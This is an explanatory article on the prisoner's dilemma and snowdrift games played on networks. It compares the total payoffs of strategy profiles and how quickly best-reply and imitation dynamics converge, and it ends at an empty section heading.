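# Prisoner's dilemma and snowdrift games on networks: total payoff and speed of convergence

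## What are the two games, and how are they played on a network?

The prisoner's dilemma and the snowdrift game are two-player games in which each player either cooperates or defects without knowing what the other will do. Biologists, economists and physicists use both to model situations where everyone gains from cooperation but each individual gains more by leaving the effort to someone else. On a network, many players each play with a fixed set of neighbours and occasionally revise their moves after looking at those neighbours. Two natural questions are how much the players earn in total and how long they take to settle down.

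### Four payoffs and one exchange

A pair of moves gives a player one of four payoffs, which game theorists label R (the reward for mutual cooperation), S (the "sucker" payoff for cooperating with a defector), T (the temptation to defect on a cooperator) and P (the punishment for mutual defection). Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2009), in *Evolutionary game theory*, illustrate the two games with these numbers:

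| Own move | Other's move | Payoff | Prisoner's dilemma | Snowdrift game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | R | 3 | 3 |
| Cooperate | Defect | S | 0 | 1 |
| Defect | Cooperate | T | 5 | 5 |
| Defect | Defect | P | 1 | 0 |

The payoffs are ordered T > R > P > S in the prisoner's dilemma and T > R > S > P in the snowdrift game. Swapping the two lowest payoffs, 0 and 1, turns one game into the other.

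The exchange has no effect on a player who faces a cooperator, who gets 5 for defecting and 3 for cooperating in both games. It does change the better reply to a defector. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting against a defector yields 1 and cooperating yields 0, so defection is better whatever the other player does (it "strictly dominates" cooperation). In the snowdrift game, cooperating with a defector yields 1 and defecting yields 0, so the better reply is always the opposite of the other player's move.

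This changes the Nash equilibria, the outcomes from which neither player can gain by changing its own move alone. The prisoner's dilemma has one, mutual defection. The snowdrift game has two in which one player cooperates and the other defects, and a third in which both players randomise. If the other player cooperates with probability x in the snowdrift game, cooperating earns 3x + 1(1 − x) = 1 + 2x on average and defecting earns 5x. The two are equal at x = 1/3, so when both players cooperate a third of the time, neither can gain by changing. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating earns 3x and defecting earns 1 + 4x, so defecting earns more for every x between 0 and 1.

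Both games are social dilemmas, which the review *Evolutionary games on graphs* defines as situations where the equilibrium does not maximise the sum of the players' payoffs. This definition fits the snowdrift game less well than the prisoner's dilemma, because the snowdrift game has several equilibria and some give a higher total payoff than others.

### The stories and the usual formulas

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation devised the prisoner's dilemma in early 1950. To test whether real players would reach a Nash equilibrium, they had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row. Albert Tucker later added the story about prisoners to explain the game to an audience of psychologists. In the story, a prosecutor holds two suspects in separate cells and offers each the same deal. If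 only one confesses, that suspect goes free. If both confess, both go to prison with early parole, and if both stay silent, both get token sentences. Staying silent is the cooperative move, but each suspect does better by confessing.

In *Mathematical Models of Cooperation*, Hauert illustrates the snowdrift game with two drivers trapped by a blizzard on either side of a drift. If both shovel, they share the work and get home. If only one shovels, both still get home, but that driver does all the work. If neither shovels, both are stuck until the snow melts. A driver should therefore shovel if they expect the other not to, and stay in the car otherwise.

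Political scientists call the snowdrift game "chicken", in which two drivers race towards each other and the worst outcome is that neither swerves. Biologists call it "hawk-dove", a contest between animals over food or territory. Hauert thinks the snowdrift game may describe much of nature better than the prisoner's dilemma, which has surprisingly little empirical support in biology. He gives the example of bacteria that secrete an enzyme against penicillin. The enzyme also protects neighbouring bacteria, so a bacterium surrounded by producers does best to make less of it, while one without such neighbours has to make it or die.

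Most papers write the payoffs as formulas with one or two parameters.

| Version | R | S | T | P | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donation game | b − c | −c | b | 0 | b > c > 0 |
| Cost-sharing snowdrift game | b − c/2 | b − c | b | 0 | b > c > 0 |
| Hawk-dove game | V/2 | 0 | V | (V − C)/2 | C > V > 0 |
| T–S plane, prisoner's dilemma | 1 | S | T | 0 | T > 1, S < 0 |
| T–S plane, snowdrift game | 1 | S | T | 0 | T > 1, 0 < S < 1 |

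The donation game is the most common form of the prisoner's dilemma. A cooperator pays a cost c to give the other player a benefit b. In the cost-sharing snowdrift game, both players receive the benefit if at least one cooperates, and two cooperators split the cost. *Models of cooperation based on the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Snowdrift game* (Doebeli and Hauert, 2005) compares the two games and points out that the second can turn into the first. If c is between b and 2b, a lone cooperator's cost exceeds its benefit, so S falls below P and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Hawk-dove, in which doves are the cooperators, changes in the same way when the value of the prize, V, exceeds the cost of injury, C, because fighting a hawk is then better than giving way to one.

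The snowdrift matrix above is the cost-sharing game with b = 5 and c = 4. It is also the hawk-dove game with V = 4 and C = 6, with 1 added to every payoff. Both formulas place R halfway between S and T, which the general ordering T > R > S > P does not require.

The 5-3-1-0 prisoner's dilemma matrix is not equivalent to a donation game. In a donation game, defecting saves the same amount c whatever the other player does, but here it gains 2 against a cooperator and only 1 against a defector. A theorem about donation games therefore need not hold for this matrix.

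Subtracting P from every payoff and dividing by R − P sets the payoff for mutual cooperation to 1 and for mutual defection to 0, leaving only T and S to vary. Every such game is then a point in the T–S plane, which Roca and colleagues use to compare games across whole regions of payoffs. The prisoner's dilemma above is at T = 2, S = −1/2 and the snowdrift game is at T = 5/3, S = 1/3. Their T values differ, although both matrices started with T = 5, because R − P is 2 in the prisoner's dilemma and 3 in the snowdrift game.

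Donation games lie on a single line on the map. EvoLudo, a collection of interactive tutorials on evolutionary dynamics, gives this line as T = 1 + r and S = −r, where r is c/(b − c). For the cost-sharing snowdrift game, the line is T = 1 + r and S = 1 − r, where r is c/(2b − c). Because r is a different ratio in each game, plots of cooperation against r can't be compared directly between the two games.

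### Putting the game on a network

Qi, Cheng and Dong, in *On Networked Evolutionary Games*, build a networked evolutionary game from three parts:

- a graph, whose nodes are the players and whose edges join those who play each other;
- a two-player game, which every joined pair plays;
- an update rule, by which each player picks its next move using only information from its neighbourhood.

*Game Theoretic Control of Multi-Agent Systems* (2016) has the same definition. *Aggregation of Evolutionary Game Dynamics on Large-Scale Weighted Networks* (Wang and Wu, 2026) extends it by giving each edge a weight, so that some neighbours count more than others.

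A player's neighbours are the players it shares an edge with, and its degree is the number of neighbours it has. Every player has degree 2 on a ring, and usually 4 or 8 on a square lattice. In many social networks, a few players have very high degree and most have low degree. In a complete graph, every player is joined to every other. A player makes one move per round and uses it against all its neighbours, so it cannot cooperate with some and defect against others in the same round.

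A strategy profile lists what every player is doing at one moment. With two moves and n players there are 2ⁿ profiles, which means 32 for a ring of five and over a billion for thirty players. An update rule gives the next profile, either with certainty or with stated probabilities, so in principle one could tabulate every transition and find where each starting profile ends up. Wang and Wu note that methods that multiply out this table cannot handle more than about thirty players in reasonable time. They get around this limit by merging players whose positions in the network make them behave identically, which works only on networks with enough repetition in their structure. Much of what researchers know about large networks comes from simulation.

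The total payoff of a profile is the sum of what all players earn from all their neighbours in one round. In a ring of five players with one cooperator and four defectors, two edges join the cooperator to a defector and the other three join two defectors. In the prisoner's dilemma, each mixed edge adds 5 + 0 to the total and each of the others adds 1 + 1, so the total is 16. In the snowdrift game, each mixed edge adds 5 + 1 and the others add nothing, so the total is 12. The average payoff per player is 3.2 in the first game and 2.4 in the second.

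Update rules fall into two broad families, which can lead to very different outcomes for the same game on the same graph. Under best reply (or "myopic") updating, a player switches to the move that would give it the highest payoff if its neighbours kept their current moves. Under imitation, a player copies a neighbour, and is more likely to copy one with a higher payoff. Best reply requires a player to know its payoff matrix and its neighbours' moves, while imitation requires only the neighbours' moves and payoffs. Those payoffs depend on the neighbours' own neighbours, so the player's next move depends on players two steps away, as Qi and colleagues observe.

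Players who imitate also cannot adopt a move that none of their neighbours is making. A network of only cooperators therefore stays that way forever under imitation, even in the prisoner's dilemma, where players using best reply would defect the first time they revised their move.

Players can revise their strategies all at once (synchronous updating) or one at a time, each seeing the result of the previous revision (asynchronous or sequential updating). *Evolutionary Games on Graphs and Discrete Dynamical Systems* (2014) treats this update order as separate from the update rule. The order can matter even with two players. Suppose both start by defecting in the snowdrift game and then make best replies. If they move together, both switch to cooperation, then both switch back to defection, and the cycle repeats forever. If they take turns, the first switches to cooperation, the second has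 no reason to change, and play stops. In the prisoner's dilemma, best replies lead to the same outcome in either order, because the best reply is always to defect.

Convergence can mean that the players reach a profile that the update rule no longer changes, or that the share of cooperators becomes steady while individuals keep switching. Cooper, Dyer and Mohanaraj (2011) prove results of both kinds for one imitation rule in *On the Imitation Strategy for Games on Graphs*. On a ring, the prisoner's dilemma and the snowdrift game both quickly reach all cooperators or all defectors. On a complete graph, the prisoner's dilemma still does so, but the snowdrift game quickly reaches a "metastable" mix of cooperators and defectors, which is long-lasting but not permanent.

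The qualification is needed because the population is finite. If players sometimes copy someone who did worse, chance will eventually eliminate one of the two moves. The remaining move has then reached fixation, and copying can no longer change anything. A convergence time for the snowdrift game is therefore ambiguous unless we know whether it measures the time to reach the mix or the time to reach fixation.

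### The well-mixed benchmark

Researchers usually judge the effect of a network against a well-mixed population, in which everyone is equally likely to meet everyone. The standard description of such a population is the replicator equation. If x is the share of cooperators, f_C the average payoff of a cooperator and f_D that of a defector, then

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(f_C − f_D).

Cooperators spread when they earn more than defectors and dwindle when they earn less. Roca and colleagues list the assumptions behind the equation: the population is infinitely large, individuals meet at random or play against everyone, there are no mutations, and the rate of change is proportional to the difference in payoff.

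For the prisoner's dilemma above, f_C − f_D = 3x − (1 + 4x) = −(1 + x). This is negative for every x, so cooperators die out from any starting point that includes a defector. For the snowdrift game the difference is (1 + 2x) − 5x = 1 − 3x, which is positive when cooperators are rarer than one in three and negative when they are commoner. Any population that starts with both types therefore moves to x = 1/3. In general the resting share is

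x = (S − P) / (S − P + T − R),

which for the cost-sharing game comes to 1 − c/(2b − c). The third is the same number as in the two-player equilibrium, but its meaning has changed: a third of the population always cooperates and the rest never do, and nobody has to toss a coin.

The average payoff at equilibrium is higher in the snowdrift game (5/3) than in the prisoner's dilemma (1), even though mutual defection has a lower payoff in the snowdrift game. If everyone cooperated, the average payoff would be 3 in either game.

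The equation also gives a rough idea of speed. Close to the resting point, the remaining distance shrinks in proportion to e^(−t) in the prisoner's dilemma and e^(−2t/3) in the snowdrift game. These rates depend on the units of payoff (doubling every payoff doubles both), but with these matrices neither game is much slower than the other. The equation can't describe fixation in the snowdrift game, because it assumes an infinite population, which has no random fluctuations.

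An imitation rule called the replicator rule links the benchmark to networks. In Hauert's description for a square lattice, a randomly chosen player and one of its neighbours, also chosen at random, compare what each earns in total from its own neighbours. If the neighbour has earned more, the player copies its move with a probability proportional to the difference. Otherwise the player keeps its own move. On a large complete graph this rule reproduces the replicator equation, so running it on a lattice changes who meets whom but not how players learn. Roca and colleagues stress that this holds only for the replicator rule. Comparing best-reply players on a lattice with the replicator equation changes both the learning and the network, so that comparison alone cannot show which made the difference.

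## Which strategy profiles earn the most in each game?

Researchers often judge outcomes in these games by the share of players who cooperate, and *Social welfare optimisation in well-mixed and structured populations* (2025) points out that they often overlook total payoff. *Evolutionary mechanisms that promote cooperation may not promote social welfare* (2024) shows that the costs of rewarding cooperators or punishing defectors can lower the population's total payoff even while cooperation rises. In the snowdrift game, more cooperation may not raise total payoff even without these costs. On a ring of six players with the payoffs used here, the group earns the same total with three well-placed cooperators as with six.

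### Counting links

Take a player with k neighbours, n of whom cooperate. The player earns nR + (k − n)S by cooperating and nT + (k − n)P by defecting, which is how *Evolution of cooperation in networks with well-connected cooperators* (2019) writes individual payoffs. To get the total, it is easier to add the payoffs at both ends of each link, as with the ring of five. If CC stands for a link between two cooperators, CD for a mixed link and DD for a link between two defectors, the total payoff is

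W = 2R·(CC links) + (S + T)·(CD links) + 2P·(DD links).

In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, a CC link is worth 6, a CD link 5 and a DD link 2. In the snowdrift game they are worth 6, 6 and 0. These are the totals for some profiles on a ring of six, which has six links:

| Profile | CC | CD | DD | Prisoner's dilemma | Snowdrift game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cooperate | 6 | 0 | 0 | 36 | 36 |
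| Alternating | 0 | 6 | 0 | 30 | 36 |
| Two opposite cooperators | 0 | 4 | 2 | 24 | 24 |
| Two adjacent cooperators | 1 | 2 | 3 | 22 | 18 |
| One cooperator | 0 | 2 | 4 | 18 | 12 |
| All defect | 0 | 0 | 6 | 12 | 0 |

Neither game pays more across the board. Suppose the two lowest payoffs differ by d, and we swap them to turn the prisoner's dilemma into the snowdrift game while every player keeps its move. Each CD link gains d, because the cooperator now gets the higher of the two payoffs. Each DD link loses 2d, because both defectors now get the lower one. So W changes by

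d·(CD links − 2·DD links).

The number in brackets is also the sum, over all defectors, of each one's cooperating neighbours minus its defecting neighbours. The swap therefore raises the total payoff if defectors have more cooperating neighbours than defecting ones overall. On the ring, where d = 1, the alternating profile gains 6 and the all-defect profile loses 12. With two opposite cooperators, each of the four defectors has one neighbour of each kind, so the total stays at 24.

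The two rows with two cooperators differ only in where the cooperators are placed. When all players in a network have the same degree, spreading out a fixed number of cooperators replaces CC and DD links with CD links. Replacing one CC link and one DD link with two CD links raises the total payoff by 2 in the prisoner's dilemma (10 − 8) and by 6 in the snowdrift game (12 − 6).

*Invasion and expansion of cooperators in lattice populations* (Fu, Nowak and Hauert, 2010) describes clusters of cooperators by comparing twice the number of CC links inside a cluster with the number of CD links around it. Compact clusters have more CC links, and thin, branching clusters have more CD links. Compact clusters shield cooperators from defectors, which can help cooperators survive when players copy each other. But for a given number of cooperators, the total payoff is lower with compact clusters than with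 branching ones under either of the matrices here, because compact clusters also leave more defectors next to each other.

### Full cooperation or alternation

R is greater than P in both games, so a CC link is always worth more than a DD link. If S + T is less than 2R, a CC link, worth 2R, is also worth more than a CD link, and full cooperation earns the most on any network. If S + T is greater than 2R, the total payoff is highest when every link is a CD link. This is possible on a ring with an even number of players and on a square lattice, where cooperators take the white squares of a chessboard and defectors the black ones.

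*Selfishness, fraternity, and other-regarding preference in spatial evolutionary games* (Szabó and Szolnoki, 2011) maps the highest-earning arrangements on a square lattice for different values of T and S, with R = 1 and P = 0. Full cooperation earns the most when T + S < 2, and a chessboard of cooperators and defectors earns the most when T + S > 2. Both cases occur in the prisoner's dilemma and in the snowdrift game, so the type of game alone doesn't determine which profile is best. The chessboard also earns the most in part of the "harmony game", where cooperating is always the better reply.

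On this map, the prisoner's dilemma has T + S = 3/2, which puts it below the line T + S = 2, and the snowdrift game is exactly on the line. Raising T from 5 to 7 in the original matrices moves both games above the line. On the ring of six, alternation then earns 42 in the prisoner's dilemma and 48 in the snowdrift game, while full cooperation still earns 36 in both. Lowering T to 4 makes full cooperation the only best profile in both games. Swapping the two lowest payoffs raises S + T by d and leaves R unchanged, so going from the prisoner's dilemma to the snowdrift game can move the optimum from full cooperation to alternation, but never from alternation to full cooperation.

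Some definitions of the prisoner's dilemma exclude the region above the line. *Efficiency of Classical and Quantum Games Equilibria* (Szopa, 2021) requires R to exceed (S + T)/2. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives nearly the same condition, but allows R to equal (S + T)/2, and names it after Rapoport, Chammah and Axelrod, who used it. When R is below (S + T)/2, two players who meet repeatedly can earn more by taking turns defecting than by always cooperating, because taking turns earns each of them (S + T)/2 per round on average.

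Szabó, Szolnoki and colleagues (2010), in *Ordering in spatial evolutionary games for pairwise collective strategy updates*, see the chessboard as another way to reach this average. Payoffs are much less equal there than when players take turns and both receive the average. On a chessboard with T = 7 and S = 0, each defector earns 28 per round from its four neighbours and each cooperator earns nothing.

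The Encyclopedia also lists a mirror-image condition, that P is at most (S + T)/2, which its author has never seen in a definition of the prisoner's dilemma. This condition determines whether the first cooperator in a population of defectors raises the total. If that player has k neighbours, W changes by k(S + T − 2P). This change is always positive in the snowdrift game, where S and T are both greater than P, but it can be negative in the prisoner's dilemma. With T = 4, R = 3, P = 2.5 and S = 0, a DD link is worth 5 and a CD link 4, so a lone cooperator lowers the total.

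Many networks don't allow perfect alternation. On a ring of five, at least one link must join two players with the same move, so if S + T is greater than 2R, the best profile has four CD links and one CC link. On a large irregular network, the best profile can be very hard to find. In the extreme case where players earn 1 for differing from a neighbour and 0 for matching, the total is twice the number of links between unlike players, as *Symbiosis as a systemic catalyst and the impossibility of coalitions* (2026) notes. Maximising it means splitting the network into two groups with as many links as possible between them, which is the famously hard max-cut problem.

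Deligkas, Eiben and colleagues (2023), in *Complexity of Efficient Outcomes in Binary-Action Polymatrix Games*, work out exactly when the problem is hard, for networks whose links can have different weights. If all links have the same underlying game, there are three easy cases:

- a CC link is worth at least as much as any other link;
- a DD link is worth at least as much as any other link;
- a CC link and a DD link together are worth at least as much as two CD links.

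When S + T is at most 2R, both games fall under the first case, and total payoff is highest when everyone cooperates. When S + T is greater than 2R, none of the three conditions holds and the problem is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every instance in reasonable time. Deligkas and colleagues conclude that "anti-coordination" games, in which players want to differ from their neighbours, are harder than games in which they want to match. This is true of the class as a whole but not of every snowdrift game. In the paper's opening example of an anti-coordination game, T = 10, R = 9, S = 2 and P = 0. S + T is 12 and 2R is 18, so full cooperation is best and no search is needed.

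### What each extra cooperator adds

Turning a DD link into a CD link adds S + T − 2P to the total payoff, and turning a CD link into a CC link adds 2R − (S + T). In the prisoner's dilemma used here, the first cooperator on a link therefore adds 3 and the second adds 1. In the snowdrift game, the first adds 6 and the second adds 0.

In the donation game, where a cooperator pays c to give a neighbour b, both add b − c. The total payoff is therefore

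W = (b − c)·(sum of the cooperators' degrees).

Each new cooperator raises the total payoff by (b − c) times its degree, whatever its neighbours do. If all players have the same degree, the total therefore depends only on the number of cooperators. If degrees vary, cooperators with more neighbours add more. In a star with one hub and ten outer players, the total is 10(b − c) whether only the hub cooperates or only the ten outer players do. In the first case the hub loses 10c and each outer player gains b, while in the second the hub gains 10b and each outer player loses c.

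McAvoy, Allen and Nowak (2019), in *Social goods dilemmas in heterogeneous societies*, compare this kind of giving with one in which a cooperator loses c once and splits a single benefit b among all its neighbours. The total payoff is then (b − c) times the number of cooperators, so a hub's cooperation adds no more to it than anyone else's. Individual payoffs can still be extremely unequal. They describe a "rich club" in which a few central players are neighbours of everyone, and the many outer players are neighbours only of the central ones. If everyone cooperates and the outer group keeps growing, each central player's payoff grows without limit while each outer player's falls towards −c, so the central players together end up with more than 100% of the total payoff.

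In the cost-sharing snowdrift game, a second cooperator on a link pays c/2 and saves the first one c/2. This moves payoff between the two players without adding any. A link with one or two cooperators is worth 2b − c and a DD link is worth nothing, so

W = (2b − c)·(links with at least one cooperator).

In the snowdrift game, every profile in which no two defectors are linked earns the maximum total payoff. On the ring of six, 18 of the 64 profiles do, with three to six cooperators each. They tie because S + T = 2R, which holds throughout the usual one-parameter version of the game, as Xiong, Yao and colleagues note in *Adaptive Payoff-driven Interaction in Networked Snowdrift Games* (2024). In the prisoner's dilemma, only full cooperation earns the maximum.

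The best profiles in this game are those in which the cooperators form a vertex cover, a set of nodes that touches every link. *Towards a Snowdrift Game Optimization to Vertex Cover of Networks* (Yang and Li, 2013) uses this connection in reverse, treating nodes as snowdrift players to find vertex covers from local information. The number of cooperators needed depends heavily on the network. A star needs only one, the hub. A square lattice needs half the players, and a complete graph needs all but one, since any two defectors there are neighbours. A low level of cooperation can therefore maximise total payoff on one network but fall short of the maximum on another.

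Full cooperation doesn't earn the most if a cooperator's cost is the same however many links it has. In the "best-shot" game that *Evolutionary network games* (2014) analyses, a player receives 1 if it or any of its neighbours cooperates, and each cooperator pays c once. Full cooperation earns everyone 1 − c. If some players defect and each of them has a cooperating neighbour, the defectors earn 1 and the cooperators still earn 1 − c, so the average is higher.

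### When players cooperate at random

In a well-mixed population, players have no fixed neighbours and so cannot arrange themselves into a pattern. Suppose each cooperates independently with probability x. A player's average payoff per interaction is then

w(x) = Rx² + (S + T)x(1 − x) + P(1 − x)².

This comes to 1 + 3x − x² in the prisoner's dilemma and 6x − 3x² in the snowdrift game. The table compares some random mixes with the pure profiles for two players.

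| How two players choose | Average payoff, prisoner's dilemma | Average payoff, snowdrift game |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 | 3 |
| One cooperates, one defects | 2.5 | 3 |
| Each cooperates with probability 1/2 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| Each cooperates with probability 1/3 | 1.89 | 1.67 |
| Both defect | 1 | 0 |

When a fraction x of the players cooperate, the payoff is d(1 − x)(2x − 1) higher in the snowdrift game than in the prisoner's dilemma. The snowdrift payoff is therefore higher when more than half the players cooperate and lower when fewer than half do.

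If S + T is at most 2R, w(x) is highest at x = 1, when everyone cooperates. For the cost-sharing snowdrift game, *Stability analysis of multiplayer games on adaptive simplicial complexes* (2021) gives the average as x(2 − x)(b − c/2), which reaches its maximum of b − c/2 only at x = 1. Many profiles are best on the ring, but only full cooperation is best here, because random defectors sometimes meet each other.

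If S + T is greater than 2R, the best mix includes some defection:

x = (S + T − 2P) / (2(S + T − R − P)).

For the prisoner's dilemma with T raised to 7, this gives x = 5/6 and an average payoff of about 3.08, slightly more than the 3 from full cooperation but well below the 3.5 from alternation. As the Stanford Encyclopedia explains, players who randomise privately cannot reach 3.5, but they could if they correlated their choices so that exactly one of them defected each time. On a chessboard, players can do this by position, with those on one colour cooperating and those on the other defecting.

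Self-interested players do not generally settle at the mix that earns the most. They earn more at equilibrium in the snowdrift game (5/3) than in the prisoner's dilemma (1) because some snowdrift players still cooperate. At the snowdrift equilibrium mix, x = 1/3, the snowdrift matrix gives a lower payoff than the prisoner's dilemma matrix, under which the same mix would earn 17/9.

Players earn more at equilibrium in the snowdrift game than in the prisoner's dilemma whenever the two games differ only by a swap of S and P. Let H be the higher of those two payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma, H is the payoff for mutual defection, so everyone earns H at equilibrium. In the snowdrift game, a cooperator earns H against a defector and R, which is greater than H, against another cooperator. Some players cooperate at equilibrium, so cooperators average more than H, and defectors earn the same average.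 If x is the equilibrium share of cooperators, the snowdrift advantage is x(R − H), which is (1/3)(3 − 1) = 2/3 here. If copying wipes out the cooperators in a finite population, this result no longer holds, and snowdrift players earn 0 while prisoner's dilemma players earn 1.

Arefin, Kabir and colleagues (2020), in *Social efficiency deficit deciphers social dilemmas*, call the gap between the best average payoff and the equilibrium payoff the "social efficiency deficit". For the matrices used here, it is 2 in the prisoner's dilemma and 4/3 in the snowdrift game. Arefin and colleagues calculate the deficit under random mixing for snowdrift games with P = 0, S = Δ and T = R + Δ, in which half the population cooperates at equilibrium. The deficit is (R − Δ)/2 when Δ is at most R/2. For larger Δ, a mix of cooperators and defectors can earn more than full cooperation, and the deficit is R²/(8Δ).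 The deficit falls as Δ rises in both ranges.

Two snowdrift players can close much of the gap if they have a way to assign roles. With the payoffs used here, a pair in which one cooperates and the other defects averages 3, as much as mutual cooperation, and neither player gains by switching. Szopa studies a version with R = 4, where players who mix independently average 2.5 at equilibrium and a pair with opposite moves averages 3. A trusted third party can raise the average to 3⅓ by choosing at random among mutual cooperation and the two profiles with one defector, then privately recommending to each player their move in that profile. Neither player gains by ignoring the recommendation. No such scheme works in the prisoner's dilemma, because a player always gains by ignoring a recommendation to cooperate.

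## Where do players end up, and how soon, when each makes the best reply to its neighbours?

Players who make best replies all end up defecting in the prisoner's dilemma, on every network and from every starting profile. In the snowdrift game, they usually end up as a mix of cooperators and defectors that depends on the network, the starting profile and the order of revisions. Snowdrift players who revise one at a time always stop switching strategies eventually, and on a small ring they stop sooner than players of the prisoner's dilemma, but they may never stop if they all revise at once.

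### Everyone defects in the prisoner's dilemma

Defecting is always the better reply in the prisoner's dilemma, so each player defects the first time it revises and never changes again. If all players revise together, play settles after one step. If they take turns in a fixed order, it settles after one round. If a randomly chosen player revises each time, the last cooperators may wait a while to be picked. When j of the n players still cooperate, the next revision picks one of them with probability j/n, so the average wait for the next switch is n/j revisions. Starting from full cooperation, these average waits add up to n·H(n), where H(n) = 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/n. For 100 players this is about 519 revisions, or roughly five per player, on any network. The final total payoff is 2P per link, which is 12 on the ring of six.

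### A threshold in the snowdrift game

Take a player with k neighbours, m of whom cooperate. Its payoff from cooperating minus its payoff from defecting is

(k − m)(S − P) − m(T − R).

With the snowdrift payoffs used here, this is (k − m) − 2m, which can have either sign. Cooperating is the better reply if

m/k < (S − P) / (S − P + T − R),

which is 1/3 here. A well-mixed population settles with this same share of cooperators, but on a network each player compares the threshold with its own neighbourhood.

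A player can only have a whole number of cooperating neighbours, so the rule sets a whole-number cutoff that depends on how many neighbours the player has. On a ring, a player cooperates only if neither neighbour does. With four neighbours it cooperates if at most one of them does, and with eight if at most two do. A player with three neighbours, one of whom cooperates, earns the same from cooperating as from defecting. Below, players keep their current move in a tie.

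A profile on a ring is therefore an equilibrium if no two cooperators are adjacent and every defector has a cooperating neighbour. The ring of six has five such profiles. Cooperators and defectors alternate in two of them, giving a total payoff of 36, while the other three have just two cooperators, on opposite sides of the ring, and a total payoff of 24.

Both totals are higher than the 12 that players end up with in the prisoner's dilemma, and something similar holds on every network. A snowdrift player can get at least S from each neighbour by cooperating, so its best reply pays at least S times its number of neighbours. If the two games differ only by a swap of S and P, the player earns that same amount under mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma. At any snowdrift equilibrium, then, no player earns less than at the prisoner's dilemma equilibrium on the same network, and the neighbours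 of cooperators earn more.

### Why players who take turns always stop

To prove that play stops, game theorists look for a potential function, a number that rises whenever a single player improves its own payoff. For these games it is

Φ = −(T − R)·(CC links) − (S − P)·(DD links).

Suppose a defector with m cooperating neighbours switches to cooperation. Its m CD links become CC links, and its k − m DD links become CD links. Φ changes by (k − m)(S − P) − m(T − R), which equals the player's own gain. A switch from cooperation to defection reverses the signs.

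In the snowdrift game here, Φ = −2·(CC links) − (DD links), which always lies between −2 times the number of links and 0. The payoffs are whole numbers, so each improving switch raises Φ by at least 1, and the players can make at most twice as many switches as there are links. In the prisoner's dilemma, Φ = −2·(CC links) + (DD links), which is highest when everyone defects.

In *Networked Anti-Coordination Games Meet Graphical Dynamical Systems*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2023) extend this kind of argument to players with different thresholds. If players revise in a fixed order on a network with L links, they reach an equilibrium within 3L rounds. This result depends on each player's best reply ignoring their own current move. Qiu and colleagues also consider players who count their own last move along with their neighbours', as a driver might when judging how crowded a lane is. Some of these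 games have no equilibrium, and taking turns can lead to cycles whose length grows exponentially with the number of players.

The argument also relies on every player wanting to differ from their neighbours. If some players want to match theirs, an equilibrium may not exist. *Equilibria and learning dynamics in mixed network coordination/anti-coordination games* (2021) gives conditions on where the matching players sit in the network that guarantee an equilibrium.

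Having only two moves speeds up convergence. *Convergence rates of random-order best-response dynamics in public good games on networks* (Misiak and Dziubiński, 2026) studies players who choose any effort level from 0 to 1 and do less when their neighbours do more. Their adjustments can keep shrinking without ever ending, and convergence becomes arbitrarily slow as the neighbours' influence approaches a critical value. Some players also delay convergence by staying inactive until their neighbours have almost settled, then becoming active and setting off a new round of adjustments.

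### Why players who move together may not stop

If all snowdrift players on a network start by defecting and revise at the same time, they switch to cooperation and back forever, as in the two-player case. *Using synchronous Boolean networks to model several phenomena of collective behavior* (2014) describes this cycle for networks of "anticonformists", who do the opposite of their neighbours.

The potential argument fails when neighbours switch at the same time, because each player's gain is calculated as if its neighbours stay put. On the ring of six, one defector switching to cooperation would raise the potential Φ from −6 to −4, but when all six switch at once, Φ falls to −12.

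Qiu and colleagues prove that synchronous play on a network with n players and L links reaches an equilibrium or a cycle of two profiles within 8L − 2n steps, so longer cycles are impossible. Their proof uses a potential function of two consecutive profiles. This works because each player can be treated as two copies, one for odd steps and one for even steps, each linked to the neighbours' copies of the other kind. A synchronous step then updates only copies of one kind, and no two of these share a link, so the potential rises as it does when players take turns. Once it stops rising, every player is making the same move as two steps earlier.

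In simulations, play settled in far fewer steps than this bound. Qiu and colleagues gave players random thresholds on six networks of 10,000 to about 28,000 players and ran 500,000 simulations on each. Synchronous best replies took 7 to 14 steps on average to reach an equilibrium or a two-cycle, and never more than 24. For one of these networks, with 10,000 players and 90,000 links, the bound is 700,000 steps. Qiu and colleagues leave open how far the bound can be tightened.

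Ramazi, Riehl and Cao (2016) prove in *Networks of conforming or nonconforming individuals tend to reach satisfactory decisions* that players who all want to differ from their neighbours almost surely reach an equilibrium, rather than cycling forever, even if some of them revise at the same time. This holds for every network and every set of thresholds, but almost sure convergence implies no limit on how long it takes.

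Penna and Viennot (2016), in *Independent Lazy Better-Response Dynamics on Network Games*, do study the time, for players who each revise with some probability at every step. If this probability is somewhat below one divided by the largest degree, two neighbours rarely move together, and the potential improves on average at every step. The expected time then grows only polynomially with the size of the network. (For games other than simple matching, the size of the payoffs also affects how low the probability must be.)

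If players revise too often, convergence time can grow exponentially. In Penna and Viennot's example, there are two equal groups, and each player is linked to everyone in the other group and wants to match them. Suppose two-thirds of the left group play white, two-thirds of the right group play black, and each player revises with probability 1/2. Everyone on the left sees a black majority, so half of the left's white players switch, and two-thirds of the left now play black. Likewise, two-thirds of the right now play white. The groups keep swapping in this way until an unlikely series of random revisions breaks the pattern. Swapping the names of the two moves in one group turns this into a game in which players want to differ, so anti-coordination games can also take exponentially long to converge.

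### The potential is not the total payoff

In the snowdrift game on the ring of six, full cooperation has the highest possible total payoff, 36, but the lowest possible potential, −12. This can happen because a move changes the potential by the mover's own gain, without counting the effect on neighbours' payoffs.

Number the players 1 to 6 around the ring and suppose that 1, 4 and 5 cooperate, for a total of 30. Player 5 has one cooperating neighbour and gains 1 by defecting. Player 4, a cooperator, then loses 2, and player 6, a defector, loses 5, so the total falls to 24. The remaining cooperators, 1 and 4, are opposite each other, and play stops. If player 4 had revised first, it would also have gained 1 by defecting and reduced the total to 24. But player 3, with two defecting neighbours, would then have switched to cooperation, giving the alternating profile and a total of 36.

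Once players are at 24, no single player can gain by moving, so they stay there unless someone makes a change that lowers its own payoff.

### Tracing every profile

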